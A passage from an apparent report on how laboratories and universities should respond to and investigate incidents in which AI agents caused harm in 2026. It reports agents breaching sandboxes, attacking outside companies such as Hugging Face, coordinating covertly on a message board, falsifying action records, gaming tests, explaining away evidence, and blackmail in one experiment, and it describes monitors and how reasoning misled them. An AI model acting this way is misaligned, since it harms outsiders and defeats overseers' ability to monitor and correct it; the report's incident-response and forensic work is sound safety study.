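An employee who reports a danger internally may be ignored, or the person who should receive the report may be part of the problem. The employee may then have to go to a regulator or the public, and needs protection from retaliation. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. That year, OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

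California has since passed a law specifically for AI developers, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which the law requires developers to report. These employees can warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what the company is doing about their report.

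The law leaves important gaps for research incidents. It protects warnings about violations of the law itself, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that breaks into one small company falls far short of this. An engineer outside the safety team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. But it may be unclear whether anyone broke the law when an agent attacked a company that no human had chosen as a target.

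In the European Union, the general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. But that act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the rules may not protect a university technician who reports an incident involving such a system.

Legal protection does not guarantee that people will speak up. Jones et al. (2021) found that significant barriers to speaking up in healthcare persist despite laws and guidance intended to protect staff. Employers can lower some of those barriers, as Anthropic did when it agreed that its employees could share confidential information with METR's investigators. Such an agreement lets staff speak to an outsider without first working out whether a whistleblower law covers them, although the initial one lasted only eight weeks. A permanent arrangement would be more useful, because employees may notice a problem long before anyone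 opens an investigation.

### When the only witness is a model

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* identifies two assumptions behind voluntary reporting: that near misses have the same causes as harmful events, and that people who see an incident can describe details that would otherwise soon be forgotten. The second assumption often fails in AI research, because an agent may work for days without anyone watching. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents taking part were the first witnesses.

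Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined that attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human to hacking or other forbidden activity, and none did.

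The agents' silence was not simply a failure to notice. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. In the few cases where an agent thought about alerting someone, the investigation gives three main explanations for why it did not:

- the agent decided that reporting was not its task;
- it saw no easy way to reach a human, and did not look for one;
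- it took the matter to the agents' shared message board instead.

One agent, for example, saw a private key in some logs and posted on the board to call for urgent containment. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agents could raise objections and act on them, but they raised them with one another.

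These counts are approximate. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search it. The search agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say that they made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The search may have missed some attempts to alert people, but probably not many, since the investigators were looking for them specifically and OpenAI has not described receiving any such warning.

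Laboratories could give every agent a simple way to contact staff and explicitly tell it to do so when needed. This would address two of the explanations, though it might do little for the great majority of agents, which never considered reporting. Scoring may also discourage honesty. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. Their position loosely resembles that of a pilot who expects to lose a licence. Laboratories could try giving credit to agents that stop and report an impossible task, but they would have to test whether this leads to more honest reports or just more agents giving up early.

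Until such measures have proved reliable, laboratories need automatic monitoring that does not depend on agents to report incidents. Like a reporting rule for staff, it should respond to observable breaches, and it should use records that agents cannot change. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents falsified the record of a command or its result, in what appeared to be small tests. A monitor that read only the transcripts could have missed a more extensive deception. Network logs kept on a separate machine would give the monitor an independent record.

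Staff still have to act on the alerts, and no-blame rules can help. Stopping a large evaluation over a false alarm wastes money and annoys colleagues, while letting it continue usually has no visible consequences. An on-call engineer who expects criticism for stopping a run therefore has a reason to let it continue. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for not stopping the run on 27 June, any laboratory can promise its engineers in writing that it will not blame them for stopping a run in good faith.

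## What should a laboratory do in the first hours and days?

Stopping the run is only the start of the response. Security teams usually consult the incident response guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards agency. The current edition, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 of April 2025, divides the work into detecting an incident, responding to it and recovering from it. It leaves out most of the detailed instructions in the 2012 edition because techniques change too fast for a fixed document, so each organisation has to write its own procedure.

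In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft concentrates on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI, so a laboratory whose own test agent attacks third parties has to adapt the guidance.

### The sequence and the reasons for it

Staff should first pause the run, along with any others in the same environment, because agents can do damage faster than people can discuss it. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, its agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July and had shared the company's internal credentials with other agents by 05:04. Pausing a virtual machine is better than deleting it or shutting it down, because pausing keeps the contents of its memory, which may include evidence.

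The next step is to cut network access, using controls that are outside the sandbox and that the agent cannot change. Programs that an agent has started elsewhere may keep running after the agent stops. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had created on its systems. The company then moved its research workloads into stronger sandboxes, which at first allowed no outbound connections.

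Credentials can also keep working after a run ends. OpenAI's agents had obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, and responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's incident, later agents found and followed public instructions that an earlier agent had left for reusing its accounts. Staff therefore need to revoke the agent's credentials, replace any keys that could generate new ones, and look for anything the agent left behind.

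A laboratory should copy the evidence before cleaning up. OpenAI later explained that rebuilding its package server in early July had also cleared the agents' message board. The company had kept the old server's storage, so investigators could still examine it. A laboratory should also suspend automatic deletion and record who handles each copy, as universities do when they sequester evidence.

Staff should next look for similar runs, because a fault in one test environment has probably affected others. They should search every run that shared the faulty condition, such as an open connection, whatever the run was testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, wider search that included training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents started by another agent.

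Staff should notify those affected without waiting for that search to finish, because only the owner of an exposed password can change it and check what else happened in the account. A useful first notice gives the account or system involved, the times, the agent's known actions, the network address it used, and a person to call. Companies whose services the agent used may need a notice too. After an Anthropic model published a malicious package, the company gave the registry's staff technical details that could help them trace the activity.

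Finally, the laboratory should write down what must change before testing resumes, and who will check that it has. It should do this early, before pressure to finish the evaluation leads staff to accept a weak repair.

### Why the run of 27 June continued

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Staff saw the 27 June alert and worked out what the agents were doing, so the failure was in escalation, which means passing a warning to people with the knowledge and authority to act on it.

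No one person seems to have had all the relevant information. Staff had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. They most needed to know because cyber evaluations were about to resume.

It is also unclear who had authority to stop the run. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but does not say whom they advised or who made the decision. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

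The event did not fit an obvious category either. Scanning a network usually suggests an intruder, but these agents were taking a hacking test, in which scanning is normal. There was no human attacker and no known victim. More worryingly, agents in separate runs were cooperating through a channel nobody had given them. That is a sign of misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, and security staff may not consider it their responsibility. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit traditional safety or security categories.

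The responders had reason to pause the test because they had already established that the agents were using the server in ways nobody intended. A laboratory that stopped a hacking test at every suspicious scan would finish few tests, but a pause of a few hours here would have caused little disruption. It would also have given the responders time to find that agents had taken administrator rights the day before. Two days after the alert, agents began running their own code on the server, which gave them lasting control over it. NIST had warned in 2012 guidance that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker goes on to attack others.

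### OpenAI's four reforms

OpenAI announced in August that it was adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing incident response plan. The procedure has four parts:

- **Triggers based on severity.** OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls.
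- **An escalation protocol.** Warnings from automated monitors and from employees will follow a set route to the people who assess them.
- **Named owners across teams.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other staff must take part.
- **Clear decision rights.** OpenAI will settle who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration.

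These reforms closely match the failures of June and July. Coordination between runs would now be a reason to escalate even if nobody considered it a security problem. However, OpenAI described much of this as work in progress, so its value depends on the details, especially who is named as responsible for each decision.

OpenAI monitors its agents' written reasoning and actions and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

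The rule reverses the presumption of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. But two half-hour delays could total an hour, and on 11 July the agents took only 29 minutes to go from uploading a file to sharing Hugging Face's credentials. The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. The June alert correctly identified a scan, but a responder might still have called it one because scanning seemed harmless in a hacking test. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own training, where human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed environments as false positives.

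It is safer if software pauses the run first and people then decide whether it may continue. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, Anthropic's monitor now blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown in severe cases and when nobody answers an alert.

Anyone who works on an experiment, including a student or a contractor, should be able to pause it, but only a named person outside the team should be able to approve a restart. Pausing should be easier than restarting because continuing by mistake may harm someone who never agreed to take part, while an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time.

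### What must change before a restart

OpenAI's restart on 7 July failed because staff had repaired the server without dealing with what the main research model might have learned while the message board was available during its training. They had removed a shared credential and blocked the flaw they knew about, but on 8 July agents running that model found a new way to leave each other messages. Restart conditions therefore have to cover the model as well as the machines.

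A developer can sometimes undo part of a model's training. In February 2026, months before its incidents became public, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. It changed the environments that had encouraged the behaviour, then resumed training from a saved version that had not yet learned it.

After the July incidents, the three institutions took different approaches:

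| Institution | What it stopped | Conditions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The ExploitGym test, all work with the main model, and some other training | Case-by-case approval, with limits on network access and requirements for monitoring and review |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models and higher-risk training environments | Blocking monitors, a search of recent transcripts and stronger isolation for high-risk tests; manual review for some training environments |
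| AISI | All related evaluations and internal access to the most capable models | Tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable |

AISI made the fastest first response, but it presented its changes as lasting improvements and did not say in its public summary which ones it required before resuming testing. Anthropic was clearer about this. By 31 August its cyber evaluations were running again with the new measures, while some high-risk training environments remained paused.

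The length of a pause is a poor measure of its quality. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI paused some for two weeks. But OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Anthropic's pause may also have been too narrow. The company stopped cyber evaluations in July, but other kinds of tests could still reach the live web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations only in October, after disclosing the false police tip and other cases. Pausing every test with live internet access would have been more disruptive, but it would have addressed the condition that made outside harm possible.

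### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

Anthropic's first incidents happened in another company's test environments, so it now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four practices:

- **Isolation.** Tests run in a strengthened sandbox without internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and evaluators verify this setup before each evaluation.
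- **Checks before the run.** Under close supervision and without internet access, evaluators have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. They also confirm that the task can be solved.
- **A stated scope.** Each prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

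Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. If an evaluation needs internet access, the company works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions.

Fairly strong evidence supports checking that tasks are solvable. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Evaluators can confirm that a solution exists and give agents an acceptable way to stop, without removing every unsolved task, which would defeat the purpose of a difficult test.

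Anthropic also asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the model has no access. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the false claim can lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. Prohibitions alone are not enough, because they can miss actions. Anthropic's instructions before the false police tip ruled out several actions but not filling in forms, which is a good reason to list what an agent *may* do.

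These practices are mostly about prevention. Anthropic's published list includes no deadline for an evaluator to report an incident, no period for keeping records, and no rule for who will contact a victim. A contract should cover all three, since two companies may each assume the other is handling them.

### Containing a model without losing the evidence

Investigators may need to rerun the model after an incident. A transcript records what an agent did once, but repeated runs can show whether it would do the same with a clearer instruction or an easier task. Anthropic has used this method on its own incidents and planned to let METR's investigators prompt the models involved.

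Running the model again can also recreate the danger. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights (the numerical values that determine a model's behaviour) of its main research model. Two days later it stopped all use of the model. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This was a sensible response to a model that had broken into two companies' systems. But if a laboratory applies such a lock without exceptions, investigators cannot test any explanation of why the model wrote what it did, even though they can still read its output.

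A laboratory can contain the model and preserve the evidence by putting the model in secure storage instead of deleting it. Staff should keep the exact version used in the incident, record a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change, and require two people to approve its release from storage. Once they have closed the known escape routes, they can let investigators question the model in a sealed environment for a limited time and a stated purpose.

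The model does not need real tools for this. In experiments on a deliberately misaligned model, Anthropic used another AI model to simulate the result of every action, so an attempted attack reached no real system. But a model may notice the simulation and behave differently. If staff are not confident they can contain a model even in a sealed environment, they should leave it locked and accept a less certain explanation of the incident.

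A university that rents a model usually cannot preserve the weights itself. On the first day, it should ask the developer to keep the exact version involved in the incident, because the developer may update or withdraw it before the investigation begins.

### A worked example at a small university

Suppose a lecturer and two doctoral students are testing whether an agent running on a commercial model can collect research data from the web. At ten one morning, a student reading the live transcript sees that the agent has found a stranger's password in public code, used it to log in to the stranger's online storage, and downloaded two folders.

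| Time since discovery | Who acts | What they do | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The student, the lecturer and the university's security office | The student pauses all the group's runs and phones the other two. The security office blocks the machine's connections, revokes the group's access keys, stops automatic deletion and copies the records. | When the student noticed, what the transcript contains, and the time and author of every action since |
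| Hour 24 | An incident lead from outside the group, the security office, the legal office and a researcher from another group | The lead warns the account's owner and the storage company, and asks the developer to keep its logs and the model version. The researcher searches all runs with the same setup. The legal office checks which authorities need a report. | A copy of each notice, the number of runs searched and the method, and any legal deadlines |
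| Hour 72 | The incident lead, with the lecturer and the security office | The lead sends the owner an update, agrees what will happen to the downloaded files, and decides whether any testing can resume. | Confirmed facts, open questions, restart conditions, and the person responsible for checking each one |

Nobody should log in to the stranger's account to see what the agent did, because that would be a second unauthorised entry. Staff should also leave the downloaded folders unopened unless they need to identify the owner or assess the harm. They should keep the password out of emails and the incident log, and record where the agent found it instead.

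The owner may mistake the warning for a scam, so it should come from an official university address, contain no link to a login page and give a telephone number that the owner can check on the university's website. If the group cannot identify the owner, the storage company probably can. The lead should send the warning even if the group does not yet know why the agent used the password, since the owner can change the password without knowing the reason.

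The group will probably not have a full explanation by hour 72, and it can keep the experiment paused while it looks for one. Before a restart, it could reasonably require a list of permitted websites, an instruction to use only credentials the group has supplied, and a monitor that blocks logins with any others. The security office could test all three by placing a fake password in a sealed copy of the environment and watching whether the agent tries to use it. If the search finds that another run entered a second stranger's account, that person should receive a warning within 24 hours of the discovery, even if the first case is almost closed.

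## How can investigators find out why an AI system acted as it did?

By hour 72, the group in that example would know what its agent had done but probably not why. The agent may have misread its instructions, or it may have learned in training to get results by any available means. A clearer prompt might correct a misreading, but a habit learned in training would probably reappear in the next task.

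### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. They treat an agent's error as the final event in a sequence, made more likely by how developers built the system and by the situation the agent was working in. Investigators need separate records for each group of causes.

| Group | What it covers | Records that help |
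|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that links the model to its tools | Standing instructions, logs from the linking code, system documentation, and a list of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent receives | The user's instructions, web pages and other outside material, and the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
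| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

Records of the system's written reasoning, its actions and their times help with all three groups. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact model version, its settings and access to the model. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

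In the Anthropic incident where Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the contextual factors included the open internet connection and the company's name, which matched the fictional target's. The cognitive error was that the model hardly ever questioned whether it had permission. The system factor would be whatever in its training made it so ready to assume permission, but investigators cannot learn this from a transcript.

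Some of these records may be deleted before anyone discovers the incident. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a university relied on the developer's copy and took 72 days to find an incident, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, that copy would have been gone.

### What an investigation should answer

METR, the outside evaluator, published its own questions after the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them. Some concern the extent and character of the behaviour:

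- Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people, or work together?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

Others concern its origin:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause?

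METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts. Anthropic published its detailed analysis of its own incidents six weeks after disclosing them, and its analysis of the AISI case 11 weeks after AISI's report.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, but its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher pointed out to them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily, but the investigators could not pursue this.

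Investigators also have to decide whether an incident was a mistake or misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", defines a mistake as harm that the system did not realise it was causing, and misalignment as knowingly acting against the user's intent. The essay lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found a more innocent explanation. In 86% of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its goals.

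Such cases are a good reason not to infer a motive from an action alone. The action can still do harm, and a model that blackmails people in 18% of runs needs attention whatever its motive.

### Reading transcripts and questioning the model

Investigators usually begin by reading the record of the agent's actions and the reasons it wrote down. Anthropic did this for the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated.

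To test that view, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise evidence that the systems were real, but interpreted it differently once it had committed to a plan.

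Investigators can also stop a transcript partway, insert a question and record the answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answers were private notes (27%) than in ordinary answers (13%).

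Opus 4.7 gave a different account. In 89% of its answers, it said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission to enter the company's systems. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, the model then answered every time that it had no permission.

An AI system's answers about why it acted can give investigators useful leads, but they are weak evidence because rewording the question can change them. Investigators should ask the same question in several ways and keep all the answers, including those that contradict the proposed explanation.

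### Changing one detail at a time

A stronger test is to rerun the scenario with one detail changed. Anthropic cut each transcript at a chosen moment, edited what the model had just seen, and ran the model from there many times. Another AI model simulated the results of longer reruns, and an automated grader counted how often the harmful action followed.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened in the reruns |
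|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Accessed the real company's site in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | No reminder of the task's limits | Stopped in 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
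| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder immediately before the action | Stopped in 90% |
| Research model | Nothing | Backed away from a real company within 10 turns in 5.5% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | 0% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | 100% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission to act, not on whether the situation was real. Its answers under questioning fit this finding, and the agreement between the two methods is more convincing than either result alone. The practical remedy is to tell the model what it is allowed to access or change.

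Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised from about 11% to 88% the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real. It carried on in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The fading effect of the reminder also suggests that the model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction within a few turns, so one sentence at the start of a 20-hour test may do little.

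The method has weaknesses. A rerun that starts halfway through includes everything the model had already done, so some of the misconduct may just continue what came before. The edited details and simulated replies may also look odd to the model.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it produces text. Anthropic used one tool that turns this activity into a description in ordinary language and another that compares it with the activity that typically precedes particular words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of those actions (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real.

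That would be striking evidence of hidden doubt if the tool were reliable, but its descriptions can be made up. Some of its other descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing", which may only describe what the model was visibly writing. Anthropic treats these results as weak support for its other findings, which seems right. This evidence alone isn't enough to accuse a model of lying or to clear it.

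### Repeating the incident with other models

Investigators cannot tell from a single transcript whether the fault belongs to one model or to many. Anthropic therefore built simulated versions of the 2026 incidents and ran eight of its production models through them. The first scenario was a hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. The second used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the sandbox boundary. The third was a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack.

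| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in programming tasks | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

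Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise, which Anthropic ran 150 times. Anthropic also calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 in that exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

An automated tester was actively trying to provoke this conduct, so the percentages do not show how likely it is in ordinary use. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model had also written that something about the situation was fake, which was correct because the exercise was a simulation. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and it found that reasoning about being tested increased during the training of o3 and later models. A newer model may therefore score well partly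 because it recognises the test. Investigators can still learn from large differences between models in the same scenario, but they can learn little from a gap of a few points.

### Retraining to test a suspected cause

None of these methods shows where a tendency came from. To test a suspected cause, researchers can train a model with that cause present and see whether the behaviour appears.

Anthropic suspected reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a version of one of the company's large models on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat. In each one, either a model had already cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

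Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations. Afterwards, it broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. In one scenario, it attacked an outside system after describing that system as real. In the simplified Hugging Face test, it attacked in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%, while none of the eight production models attacked in any run.

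This is the best evidence so far that cheating in training can lead to attacks on outsiders, but it does not prove that cheating caused the incidents of 2026. The 80 environments exposed the model to a higher concentration of flaws than a normal training run, which mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Qi and colleagues conclude only that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor. They also found that the retrained model looked well behaved in ordinary alignment tests, so a laboratory cannot use good results on such tests to rule out this cause.

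Anthropic had less success in finding out why Mythos 5 explained away evidence. It found milder forms of this behavior in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. It did reduce the behavior in a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training by adding more training environments in which a task has a legitimate obstacle and the model is rewarded only for accepting that it cannot finish. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

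Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. It now calls that decision a mistake. Investigators should also ask for records of training decisions like this one, which they would miss if they examined only the model and the sandbox.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

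In July, Anthropic said its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because its prompts had told the models they had no internet access and because the newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. The company admitted, though, that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have.

By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment failures. The first alignment failure was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing in the simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, after the experiments described above, Anthropic judged these cases more serious than any it had reported before, though not a new kind of misalignment.

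Anthropic had changed how much it trusted the models' own account, although the facts about the open connection were the same. The reruns also undermined its most encouraging example, because the research model that stopped in the real incident did so in only 5.5% of repeats. In July, Anthropic had warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases, but had still said the facts gave it "cautious optimism".

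Even a hurried first report can separate facts from explanations. "The model wrote that the target was simulated" is a fact anyone with the transcript can check, while "the model believed the target was simulated" is a theory. A provisional report should list possible causes without ranking them, name the tests still to be done and give a date for the next update. It should also avoid saying which kind of failure the incident was, particularly when one answer suits the company better.

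Later reports need corrections too. The day after publishing its September analysis, Anthropic corrected the time the malicious package had stayed online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of systems the research model had entered from several to one. Both errors had made the incidents look worse than they were.

### How far to trust the records and the analysts

An AI system's written reasoning may not be what caused its action, and it can mislead readers. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the model's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning may mislead human reviewers too, so a reviewer could read the actions first, decide what they appear to show, and only then read the reasoning.

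The record of actions can also be false. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. The investigators searched for falsification subtler than these small tests and found none, but skilled falsification is hard to detect.

Missing records were more common than forged ones. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's computing environment had been reset. None gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. To check how complete their collection was, they took 100 random messages from the agents' shared board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators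 could use the same check if they have two sets of records that should match.

The volume of material is another problem. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. Their AI search agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators missed some of the agents' errors for some time, expect that others remain, and could not rule out deliberate deception by a model that had taken part in the attack. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody could have read so much in six days, so without the agents the investigation would realistically have been much smaller.

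Anthropic also relied on AI graders for its percentages. It is most confident in comparisons between two versions of the same test, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so for both. The difference between 69% and 0% for Opus 4.7 is therefore better evidence than the 69% itself. Investigators can reduce the remaining risk by using a model that was not involved in the incident, hiding a few known cases in the material to see whether it finds them, and having people read a random sample in full.

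### Flawed tasks and misleading prompts

Several causes of the 2026 incidents lay with the people who set the tests. The creators of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the required way. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents given such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the shared message board. The task that led to the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May was also impossible, though OpenAI had not intended it to be.

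In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the model's target became unavailable before the model finished its task. In one, the test environment automatically shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours. In the other, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to stop seven more times before the session ended, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

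Anthropic tested the effect of changing the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty if it had a valid reason. In reruns from the point where the target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns. From a later point, when it was already producing arguments about whether the internet was real, it gave up within 10 turns in only 40% of reruns. An exit is therefore easy to add and effective, provided that it works and the model is told about it early.

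The prompts also contributed. All four wrongly ruled out internet access, and none specified which systems were off limits. A person given the same briefing might also have been confused at first, but few would go on to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, as Mythos 5 did, and still think they were in an exercise.

The replications show that both the test and the model were causes, though laboratories may be tempted to blame only the test. In the hacking exercise, every model faced an impossible task, yet the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5, a difference the task cannot explain. The model alone cannot explain the results either, because adding a single note cut Opus 4.7's rate from 69% to zero. Repairing either the test or the model might have prevented harm. But if a laboratory repairs only the test, the model could still cause harm when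 a customer gives it an impossible task, and customers are unlikely to check beforehand that a task can be solved.

The lecturer's group could use the same reasoning on a small scale. It could run the agent in a sealed copy of the environment, with a fake password in place of the stranger's, 50 times under each of three conditions: with the original prompt, with an added instruction to use only the credentials supplied, and with the original prompt but a task that the agent can finish without a password. If the agent uses the fake password much less often with the added instruction, the missing instruction was probably a cause. If it uses the password only when it can't finish the task otherwise, the group should repair the task. If it uses the password about as often in all three conditions, the group should report the result to the model's developer, because only the developer can examine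 the training.

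## Who should investigate, and how independent must they be?

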